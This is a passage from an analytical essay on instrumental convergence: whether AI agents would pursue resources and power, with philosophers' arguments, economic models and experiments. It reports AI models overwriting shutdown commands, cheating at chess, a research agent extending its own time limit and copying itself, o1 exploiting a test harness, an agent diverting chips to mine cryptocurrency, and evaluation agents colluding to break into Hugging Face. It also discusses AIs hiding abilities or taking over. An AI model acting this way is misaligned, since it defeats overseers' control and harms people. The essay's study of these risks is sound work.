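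Finally, the agent meets little resistance. The model can include other agents only if the agent can already predict how they will respond, and it treats the result of every action as certain. In the worked case, if the residents defended themselves so that using their region took 7 units instead of 2, the agent would make only 9 paperclips by using it, compared with 10 otherwise. It would then leave the residents alone even if it cared nothing for them. Uncertainty could also deter it. If people would switch the agent off after a failed attempt, before it had made any paperclips, it would need a better than 71% chance of success to risk a certain 10 paperclips for a possible 14.

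## Whether finding resources useful means pursuing them

Thorstad grants that money would help him with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI could likewise find chips and electricity useful without setting out to take them.

### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence starts with what would help an agent and infers what agents are likely to do. Thorstad splits the argument into three claims, each stronger than the one before. Applied to resources, they are:

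1. More resources would make success more likely for a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue more resources.
3. They would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad mostly accepts the first claim. The second depends on what else the agents care about and what they would have to give up to get the resources. The third depends on how much they want. Most people work for a salary, few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the idea of ruling unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

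People who defend the third claim often argue that developers will build misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals people would not want it to have. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to overthrow anyone. The argument works only if the AI barely minds disempowering humanity, or wants something else so much that it would do so anyway.

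Thorstad agrees that training can give a system the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another learned in training to collect keys as well as open chests, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But these were very simple systems, and he expects language models to understand much better what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

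That exchange is weak evidence because it shows only that GPT-4o could recognise an outrageous plan, not how it would behave with tools, a task and a less obviously outrageous option. Thorstad's stronger argument is that no known training failure comes close to the degree of misalignment that the third claim requires.

Turner and colleagues' theorem that most reward functions favour keeping options open doesn't establish the third claim either. An agent that keeps its options open might be preparing to save the whales. Thorstad also describes a trick he calls Dreamland, in which developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the rest of the world has two, 98% of the ways to assign 100 different rewards to these states put the highest reward in Dreamland.

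If the theorem predicts behaviour, most agents would therefore choose to count sheep forever, and developers could easily make them safe. A clever agent would more likely notice that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them similarly. But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown has the same weakness.

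Thorstad makes a similar point using himself as the example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most ways of shuffling his values among the four options would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. The comparison assumes that training shapes an AI's values about as reliably as upbringing shaped his, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it does.

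### Choosing goals at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow tests the second claim with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows. Sia maximises expected utility and gives every possible history of the world a number for how much she likes it.

Gallow treats Sia's desires as a random draw. He assumes that every history has the same expected value to her, that high and low values are equally likely, and that how much she values one history is independent of how much she values another. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer option A to option B or B to A, whatever A and B are.

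Small biases appear when there are more than two options or several choices in a row. Sia tends to favour options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option leads to a certain outcome and two others each lead to a coin toss between two further outcomes. If the values she places on outcomes are drawn at random from the same bell curve, she picks the certain option about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%. Averaging two random values makes extreme results rarer, so a coin toss is less likely than the certain option to be the best or the worst.

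She also tends to keep her desires. If she keeps them, she can choose between two prizes later, but if she changes them, her new self will always take the first prize. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping her desires, so she keeps them about two-thirds of the time.

She also tends to leave herself more choices. If she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one, she lets the first go 90% of the time because her favourite is probably among the other nine.

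Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, and says we shouldn't think it more likely than not that Sia will choose to acquire them. A bias towards having more choices need not favour survival or wealth. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, facing the same choice again if she survives. Roulette opens up more later choices, so a Sia with random desires will usually play.

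Gallow also points out that pursuing something has drawbacks. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take. Some people reply that acquiring resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know what the drawbacks would be for Sia without knowing her desires.

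A common reply to Gallow is that none of his models contains an action that resembles acquiring resources. His main result compares one complete plan with another, while instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. A plan that starts with building a tool might do worse half the time when compared with any given plan that doesn't, even if nearly all of the best plans start that way.

An invented example shows where the two sides disagree. An agent has ten days to move a wall. Each day it can push the wall one metre left, push it one metre right or leave it alone. On the first day it can instead build a machine that will move the wall five metres at a time on the other nine days. The machine makes each push stronger but gives the agent no extra choices.

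| What the agent wants | Whether it builds the machine |
|---|---|
| The wall as far left as possible | Yes, because it can move the wall 45 metres instead of 10 |
| The wall as close as possible to a random spot within 45 metres, in whole metres | The machine is better for 66 of the 91 spots, pushing by hand is better for 16, and 9 are ties |
| A random number for every complete sequence of moves, as Gallow assumes | 25% of the time, the same as any other first move |

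In the last row, each of the four first moves leads to the same number of sequences, so the machine has no advantage. This result comes from Gallow's assumption that we can't infer from an agent's liking one history whether it likes another. If so, knowing that Sia loves a world with a million paperclips would not help us predict how she feels about a million and one. His theorem is correct for the desires he describes, but few real goals are like that, and we can conclude little from it about agents that want more of something or want something in a particular place.

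Assuming that an AI's desires are random may be the wrong starting point. Gallow mentions but sets aside the possibility that an AI trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. If that is true, we could learn more by studying how training shapes goals than by counting possible goals.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies to Gallow with an argument that doesn't rely on random desires. If people can override an agent before it finishes, it is less likely to succeed, so almost any agent that is sure of its goal would do better if people were less likely to step in. The same reasoning applies to a shortage of chips. But Clark concedes that without knowing how large the benefit is, this gives "an incentive, not a prediction". He also accepts that an agent unsure of its goal might want people to keep their veto, because they could correct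 its mistakes.

### Extreme amounts or moderate ones

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Sharadin asks what it means for acquiring resources to "promote" a goal. The obvious answer, that it makes success more likely, doesn't specify what acquiring resources is being compared with.

He gives the example of Artie, who will get a job if he writes to either the head of the department or the dean, but not if he writes to the college president. If Artie doesn't write to the head, he'll write to the dean. His chance of getting the job is therefore the same whether or not he writes to the head, so a simple comparison between writing to the head and not writing to the head implies that doing so does nothing to promote his goal, even though it guarantees him the job. Sharadin's solution is to compare actions in pairs:

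doing X rather than Y promotes a goal if the goal is more likely to succeed given X than given Y

Writing to the head rather than the president promotes Artie's goal, but writing to the head rather than the dean does not.

The same test divides the claim that an AI would seek "extreme" amounts of resources into two.

| Comparison | True for almost any goal? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring extreme resources rather than none | Yes | Only if the agent has no other choice |
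| Acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources | No | Yes |

Sharadin compares the first row to an argument that a man named Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, because he'd be better off eating people than eating poison. That is true, but it should worry people only if Brett is likely to face that choice. Sharadin's counterexample to the second row is his own goal of buying a stick of gum at the corner store, which is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. He also suggests that society could give every agent a basic income, so that none would have to choose between extreme resources and nothing.

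The distinction is useful because defenders of the argument often support the dangerous comparison with examples of the harmless one. But for AI to be dangerous, extreme resources only have to help with the goals of some of the powerful agents that people build, not with almost every goal. A basic income wouldn't satisfy an agent that wanted as much of something as possible.

Measuring only the chance of success also suits goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't, such as buying gum, but many goals can be partly achieved. Sharadin considers a view on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better, so that counting 99% of the sand on a beach is better than counting 50%. He argues that this view doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either. More resources would still seem to help with counting sand, so the question is how common such goals will be.

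Sharadin also distinguishes having a reason from having a strong one. An agent might have some reason to acquire extreme resources but a much stronger reason to do something else. He thinks the reasons to acquire such resources are probably very weak, though nobody has measured their strength in any real system.

### When power predicts a choice

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives the most careful defence of the second claim. He defines an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to the possible outcomes. For example, an agent that can make rain either 20% or 80% likely has more power over the weather than one that can only make it 50% likely. Like Gallow, he considers an agent with randomly chosen goals, but he doesn't assume that how much it values one outcome is unrelated to how much it values another.

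If one position offers everything another does and something extra, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends what the agent can do in every direction, an agent that cares about anything will almost certainly choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or compute might extend an agent's power in this way, because they help with whatever the agent wants. Such an agent would also accept at least a small risk to get them.

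Real choices seldom meet this condition, as Tarsney acknowledges, because getting one thing usually means giving up another. An agent that spends a week earning money for chips can't spend that week on its task. Tarsney proves that no definition of power could rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. Which is better depends on the agent's goals. In this table, 1 means complete satisfaction and 0 means none.

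| Agent | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of making one outcome three times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome and is happy with the other nine | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Wants one outcome and dislikes the other nine | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from disasters, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of its favourite outcome. Nobody can say which of the two powers an agent would choose without knowing which kind it is. Similarly, one agent might want more chips to speed up its work, while another might prefer a contract guaranteeing the chips it already has.

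The theory predicts more about an agent close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to make any outcome certain. No expected-utility maximiser could do better than that, but whether an agent sought it would still depend on what it stood to lose. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent, its present prospects are worth 0.5, and a failed attempt would leave it with 0. It would try if its chance of success were above 50%. If its present prospects were worth 0.95, it would need a chance above 95%.

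Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict relatively little about AI agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope to get near absolute power and seeking more power is risky. It would predict more about a single system far more capable than everyone else. He adds that the exact odds may matter less than they seem, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is alarming. This makes Gallow's refusal to give better than even odds less reassuring.

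One agent can also gain power without another losing it. In Tarsney's example, friends who would all happily accept any pizza topping each have absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when agents want incompatible things and won't defer to one another, as when two agents each want the same computer chips for itself. Tarsney also notes that an agent might dislike seeking power, in which case no form of power would be certain to attract it.

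### Tests and simulations

These arguments don't settle whether real agents would pursue resources, so the question needs evidence about how such agents behave. A convincing experiment would give an agent a task, put extra resources within its reach without mentioning them, and vary whether they helped with the task. If the agent took them only when they helped, it would be using them as a means to its goal. If it took them either way, it might want them for their own sake, or might only be copying behavior from its training data.

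Few published tests come close to that design. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reviews the evidence and compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach apes language. It notes that experimenters often measure power-seeking by whether a model evades human control or wins by illegitimate means. In one experiment, agents playing chess against a strong program sometimes altered the board in their own favour, especially when researchers had told them they couldn't win by normal play. In another, models ordered to shut down partway through a series of maths problems sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when researchers had told them not to.

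Neither experiment offered the models more compute, money or energy. The chess instruction also suggested that only cheating would work. A model that overwrote the shutdown command might have valued its survival as a means of finishing the maths. But it might also have learned in training that finishing tasks earns reward, and so given finishing the maths more weight than the instruction to allow shutdown.

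The InstrumentalEval test covers more kinds of behaviour. Its six subtasks look for signs that a model is evading shutdown, hacking computers, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned or deceiving people. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses it on successive training versions of OLMo-3, an open language model. Another AI model scores each response from 0 to 1, and any response above 0.5 counts as instrumental.

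Two of these subtasks involve resources, since hacked computers and extra copies could both give an agent more computation. But the test scores what a model writes, so a model could score highly by writing a story about a scheming AI without sharing that AI's goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* itself cautions that a high score doesn't establish an internal goal or show that the behaviour would continue in other settings.

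*Instrumental Choices* (2026) studies agents' actions, including resource acquisition, instead of their written answers. The agents work at a command line among realistic files, logs, tools and company policies, with few hints that might push them towards misbehaviour. This largely removes the objection that researchers told the agent to misbehave. However, each model's overall rate combines resource acquisition with resisting shutdown and taking shortcuts that may not be instrumental goals, so it doesn't show how often agents take resources.

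Each model's overall rate is based on 168 samples, enough to detect a common behaviour but not a rare one. If an agent never misbehaved in 168 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 1.8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company running a million tasks a day would see about 18,000 daily incidents.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, control characters on a grid where energy is scarce. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1 and reproducing uses 150. A character that runs out dies. Food sources grow back over time. The researchers described the surroundings and the available actions to the models but did not tell them to survive.

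The characters gathered food, and some reproduced or shared food when it was plentiful. When food was extremely scarce, the most aggressive models attacked other characters in over 80% of cases. In another version, the researchers told characters to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly poison zone. The share that obeyed fell from 100% without the poison to 33% with it.

These results don't fit Bostrom's argument well, although they look like evidence of a drive to acquire energy. When the characters had no other goal, they can't have been gathering energy as a means to one. The treasure experiment did give them a goal, and most of them gave it up to stay alive. An agent that valued survival only as a way of getting the treasure would have gained nothing by staying safely on the near side.

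Role-play is at least as good an explanation. Language models' training data includes many stories and games in which characters eat, fight and fear death, and a simulation with energy levels and a list of possible actions strongly resembles a game. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* also attributes the behaviour to patterns that models pick up from their training data. If this is right, the behaviour came from human writing, and a model trained on different data might not show it. But a model that copied these patterns could still do damage if it controlled real equipment.

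### Agents that took more than they were given

Some of the most direct evidence comes from developers who caught their systems exceeding set limits. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI built an agent that wrote and ran machine-learning experiments. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the agent tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept starting new copies of itself until a person stepped in.

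A longer time limit gives the agent more compute, so the first case fits the argument about resources, because the agent needed more compute to finish its task and tried to get it. But the agent could edit the file that contained the limit, and changing one number was the easiest way to make the error go away. The endless copying did nothing to help the agent's experiments, so it may have been an ordinary programming mistake.

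OpenAI described a similar case in its 2024 safety report on o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. During a test of hacking skills, the machine that o1 was supposed to attack failed to start. The model looked for the cause, found a weakness in the system that ran the test, and used it to get the answer another way. OpenAI said this showed key elements of instrumental convergence, because o1 had gained extra access when its original task proved impossible.

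The test had asked o1 to break into a computer, so o1 was using the skill the researchers wanted to measure, but on the wrong machine. It used its new access to get the answer it had been asked to find. This supports a modest version of Thorstad's second claim, that agents sometimes take more access when a task requires it, but it doesn't support his third claim.

A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported a more direct case in late 2025. The team was training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and is rewarded for the successful ones. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, which the team traced to the agent. ROME had diverted some of the chips meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency, although none of its tasks required that.

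ROME's case comes closest of these to Omohundro's chess robot, because the agent turned compute into something like money without being told to. The team saw the mining as a side effect of training with rewards, and its account doesn't indicate what the agent would have done with the proceeds. If it had no use for them, the mining wasn't a means to anything. ROME may have started mining by chance, since agents in training try many actions more or less at random and instructions for mining are common in the code that language models learn from. Without a controlled comparison, nobody can tell whether ROME mined because mining would help with its tasks.

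The largest known incident had little to do with resources. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

A group of agents that large could have tried to take over a lot of computing power. METR concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. A likely explanation is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Knowing how the scorer works is clearly useful to agents trained to score well, while extra chips might not have raised their scores.

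The incident still fits a broader version of instrumental convergence. Tarsney counts information as a source of power, because an agent that learns something without giving anything up can always ignore it and so never loses an option. These agents pursued information far beyond what their evaluation allowed and did serious harm in the process, apparently without aiming to gain more compute, money or energy.

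## Whether an AI would want the resources humans depend on

The agents that exceeded their limits took computing time, files and access, none of which people need to stay alive. A much larger system could threaten people's food or electricity without any hostility, by using the same land and power for something else. The danger depends on how much its needs overlap with people's and what it would give up by leaving them their share.

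### Where the needs overlap

| Resource | What people use it for | What an AI's industry would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Food, homes, forests | Solar farms, mines, factories, data centres |
| Sunlight | Crops and warmth | Solar power |
| Electricity | Homes, hospitals, industry | Chips, robots, factories |
| Fresh water | Drinking and irrigation | Cooling, and washing silicon in chip factories |
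| Metals | Buildings, vehicles, wiring | Chips, solar panels, wiring |
| Climate | Weather that suits bodies and crops | Any conditions in which machines can get rid of heat |
| Oxygen | Breathing | Almost nothing |

Electricity is the most direct overlap between an AI's needs and people's, because homes and data centres often draw on the same grid. An AI could avoid some conflicts over other resources by cooling its machines with seawater, recycling metals and putting solar farms in deserts.

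Land is harder to share than the energy figures suggest. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, calculates that human bodies need only 800 gigawatts in total, at 100 watts each. He uses this figure, about a quarter of the world's present electricity supply, to show how little energy an AI would have to spare to keep humanity alive if it wanted to. But people eat crops, which turn very little of the sunlight they receive into food. Farms cover roughly a third of the world's land and receive about 9,000 terawatts of sunlight, over 10,000 times what human bodies use. An AI that left people 800 gigawatts but took the farmland would have to find another way to feed them.

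An AI wouldn't compete with humans for a resource it didn't need, but it would also have no reason of its own to look after that resource. Machines don't breathe, for example, and oxygen corrodes many of their metals, so an AI that didn't care about people would lose little if its factories made the air poisonous.

### On Earth and beyond it

At first, a self-improving AI would depend on Earth's industry, which people own and run. It would compete with them for electricity, water and building land while relying on them for supplies. Later, it could build with material from asteroids and other planets, and run on sunlight that never reaches Earth. Earth would then supply a tiny share of what the AI used.

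The most dangerous period for people would probably come when machines could run mines and power plants without human help but had little industry in space, because the AI would still need Earth's resources but would no longer need people. It could also outgrow those resources quickly. If a machine economy started with all of today's electricity supply and doubled it every year, it would take less than 12 years to reach the most that solar power on Earth could provide.

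### Enough sunlight for everyone

The physicist Tipler (2015) argues in *AI's Will Save Us All* that humans and AIs have no reason to fight, because humans are adapted to a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. He predicts that they "will leave the Earth, and never look back", just as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley.

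The comparison does little to support Tipler's argument. Millions of people still live in the Rift Valley, and those who left settled almost every other habitable place, often harming the animals already there. Tipler also allows that AIs might take apart the Moon or Mars, but doesn't explain why they would treat the Earth differently.

The numbers are a better reason than the history to think an AI might leave humans the sunlight they need. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky answers that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. The AI would still be slightly worse off if it left the gap, so it would need some reason to do so.

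Discussing their model of regions and resources, Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise argue that an AI able to get more energy elsewhere could still take the Earth's as well. They estimate that each square metre of land receives on the order of 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10^8 joules in plants and other living matter. By those figures, burning everything alive on land would release only about as much energy as the land receives from the sun in ten days. An AI would therefore have much more reason to want the land under a forest, for its sunlight, than the wood.

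Yudkowsky's analogy shows that wealth alone doesn't make anyone generous. But if the AI has any concern for people, it matters a great deal that sparing them would take so little of the Sun's energy. An AI that valued their survival at a thousandth of everything it could do with the Sun would give up a two-billionth of that energy to keep them alive. Yudkowsky asks why anyone who could make an AI care about people would also need the solar system to be large. One answer is that a much weaker concern would be enough in a large solar system.

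The AI would still have to care about living people in particular. Yudkowsky notes that if Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. However, the values of an AI trained on human writing might not be random in this way.

The two-billionth figure also applies only at the end of the AI's expansion. The Earth is the nearest source of energy and materials, and at first it would be almost the only one. Suppose the AI could collect as much energy in space as on Earth, and its supply in space then doubled every year. Giving up the Earth would reduce its energy by half at first, by about a thousandth after ten years and by about a billionth after 30. People might already be dead by the time the AI could spare them with little loss of energy. Competition could make the early loss harder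 to accept. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab resources in space among the expected challenges, and whoever held back in such a race could fall behind.

An AI might also want the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and treats this mass as material for computers. An AI that took the Sun apart would have to light Earth artificially or let it freeze. Replacing the sunlight would take only one two-billionth of the Sun's present output, but keeping people alive would then require deliberate effort.

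### What people could sell

An AI that didn't care about people might still want to trade with them. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Hall argued in 2007 that powerful AIs would behave ethically because they would profit from trade. The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* uses energy to illustrate how a person and an AI could both gain from trade. In its example, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, she uses 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 she would need to make the hamburgers herself. The AI gets a video by using 10 joules to make the hamburgers, instead of 20 to make the video itself.

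But the AI has saved only 10 joules, and the person used 10,000 to make that possible. If the AI took her 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 videos. Trade is better for the AI only while taking the energy would be difficult or use too many resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion from their model, and think trade would be the easiest option only while the AI wasn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

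Even an AI that never stole anything could leave people unable to live on their wages. Yudkowsky's example is horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived but couldn't always earn the price of their hay. Epoch AI makes the argument with a standard formula for economic output:

output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. AIs that can do any job count as labour, and their number can grow quickly, but land stays fixed.

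Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1 (round figures for illustration), and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold. Wages fall by half and land rents rise about 500-fold, so a day's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Epoch AI thinks better technology could keep wages up for many years. In this formula, though, better technology raises rents in the same proportion as wages, so a day's pay would still rent only a thousandth as much land. People who owned no land could feed themselves only if growing a meal took far less land than before.

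In January 2025, a writer at Epoch AI guessed that wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The formula shows how this could happen, but the odds are his judgement.

Several economists think people could still earn a good living. Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that comparative advantage would protect human jobs if something limited the amount of AI but not people, such as a shortage of compute or legal caps on data centres' use of land and energy. This fits Restrepo's finding that wages approach the value of the compute needed to replace a worker, which is high when compute is scarce. *What will remain for people to do* adds that customers might prefer some work done by humans. That preference would sustain wages only while the customers were people with money to spend.

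Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also earn money from investments. In the example above, landowners would collect 500 times the rent. People's prospects would then depend far more on what they owned than on the work they could do.

All of this assumes that the AI respects human property. *AI rights for human safety* discusses a proposal to give AIs economic rights, so that both sides would have more to gain from trade than from conflict. One reader asks whether capable AIs with property rights wouldn't soon own everything. If so, people might lose their land legally, by selling it a little at a time.

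### Goals that more would not help

The paperclip agent with 10 units of energy would gain nothing by using its neighbours' region if it wanted only 10 paperclips, because it could already make that many. But if each paperclip had a 5% chance of being faulty, and the agent wanted the best possible chance of having 10 good ones, it would gain by using the region to make spares.

| Units of energy | Chance of at least ten good paperclips |
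|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% |
| 11 | 89.8% |
| 12 | 98.0% |
| 14 | 99.96% |
| 20 | All but about 1 in 2 billion |

Using the region would raise the agent's supply to 14 units and its chance of success from about 60% to 99.96%, giving it a strong reason to do so. Its reason to seek six more units would be extremely weak, but if it cared about nothing else, that would still be enough for it to use a second inhabited region. However, a 1 in 1,000 risk that people would catch it and switch it off before it made anything, or a slight concern for the people living there, would be enough to deter it from using the second region.

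Developers could instead build an AI that accepts any plan that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Twelve units would be enough for an AI that needed only a 95% chance of success. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that such an AI might still build a powerful assistant that pursued the goal without limit, since that plan would also be good enough. Yudkowsky suggests that this could even be the plan that takes the least effort.

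He also doubts that companies would settle for a modest AI. If OpenAI built one that went to live in the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. Solving problems such as curing cancer takes persistence, so training will favour it. If an AI ended up with a hundred goals, one open-ended goal could be enough to make it want more energy.

An AI can be persistent without wanting unlimited resources, however. Yudkowsky's main example is o1's behaviour in its hacking test, but OpenAI's account ends with the model reading the answer, not collecting more machines. Companies profit from an AI that works persistently on a customer's problem, but they have little reason to want one that keeps acquiring resources afterwards. An open-ended goal would also have to compete with the AI's other goals, which might include some concern for people. Still,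 every powerful AI would need limited goals, because one without them might be enough to do the damage.

### As long as it needs people

Today's data centres depend on people who balance the grid, deliver fuel and replace broken parts, and on many more who make the parts. An AI that harmed these people before it had machines to replace them would cut off its own supply of chips and electricity. Until it had those machines, this dependence would protect people even from an AI that cared nothing for them, as long as the AI understood that it needed them.

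The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that some of this protection would survive even if the AI became far stronger than any government. He imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which people own. If people can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't punish it but can move their business to a rival AI, it takes only a moderate share so that they stay. If it has no rivals, it taxes people like an autocrat who wants productive subjects. It prefers taxing to stealing everything if:

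δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, s is what it can take in each later year, and T is the yearly tax. The discount factor δ is how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's. Suppose theft yields 100 tonnes in the first year and 20 in each later year, because people stop mining what they can't keep, while a tax yields 50 tonnes every year. The AI then prefers the tax if δ is at least 0.625. Thompson expects it to be patient enough, because software has no natural lifespan.

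He also considers an AI that gets only one chance to take anything. People could then mine only enough zinc for themselves and promise more if the AI paid in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

This conclusion depends on s being small. If the AI had robots that could work the seized mines and extract 80 tonnes a year, stealing would beat taxing no matter how patient the AI was. Patience might even make stealing more likely, because a patient AI would have more reason to spend years building the robots. Thompson replies that a superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than mining, and would leave that to people. That is plausible while robots and chips are scarce. Once they were plentiful, the AI would compare what people produced on a piece of land with what machines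 could produce there.

Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them, though it might harm them through pollution, in which case they could pay it to stop. But it's hard to see what they could offer a system that already had everything it wanted.

Both sides would also suffer losses in a war, which gives them a reason to make a deal. Suppose an AI and humanity dispute 100 units of a resource, the AI has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 20 units by fighting, whoever won. On average, war would leave the AI with 50 units and humanity with 10, so both would do better with any deal that gave the AI between 50 and 90. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 99% and each side's losses fell to 1 unit, the AI would accept no less than 98. The two sides could still avoid a war, but people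 might not keep enough to live on.

A deal would also be hard to keep while the AI was growing stronger. People who expected to lose their bargaining power would have reason to switch the AI off early. If the AI expected this, it would have reason to hide its abilities or strike first.

Yudkowsky and Soares make their case at length in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its website, *Resources for Chapter 5*, lists trade with humans and the size of the universe among the objections the book answers. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central claim unproven, partly because the book doesn't settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what would happen before the first superhuman system. An AI's dependence on people matters to both questions, because an AI that tried to take over too early would lose the industry that kept it running.

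80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, among the critiques of the book. Whether or not the book's argument is unfalsifiable in general, researchers can observe how much AI still depends on people. For example, they could track how much of the work machines can do without human help, from mining materials to getting a data centre running. Korinek, who cowrote the study of explosive growth across the economy, argues in *The economics of transformative AI* that an economy could eventually run "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines", though no present supply chain comes close to that.

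### What shortages do to the balance

A shortage makes an AI depend more on the people who can supply what it lacks, but it also makes the resources those people hold more valuable to the AI. In the earlier example of a data centre with idle chips, each extra kilowatt was worth $2.00 an hour on top of the cost of electricity. At that rate, the 10 megawatts used by a nearby town would be worth $20,000 an hour to the data centre, but nothing to one with power to spare.

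Engineers who could get another 10 megawatts out of the local power station would also be worth $20,000 an hour to the AI. The shortage therefore helps people who can supply electricity and hurts those who only use it. The AI would have reason to pay a grid engineer well and to outbid a pensioner who needs electricity for heating.

Shortages also slow the AI down, which gives people more time to correct its goals or switch it off. Whether the delay would make people safer depends on its cause. If robots were hard to build, the AI would need human workers for longer. If rockets were the obstacle, the Earth would remain its only source of land and energy for longer. The worst combination for people would be robots that are easy to build and rockets that are hard to build, because the AI would stop needing human work long before it could get resources from anywhere else.
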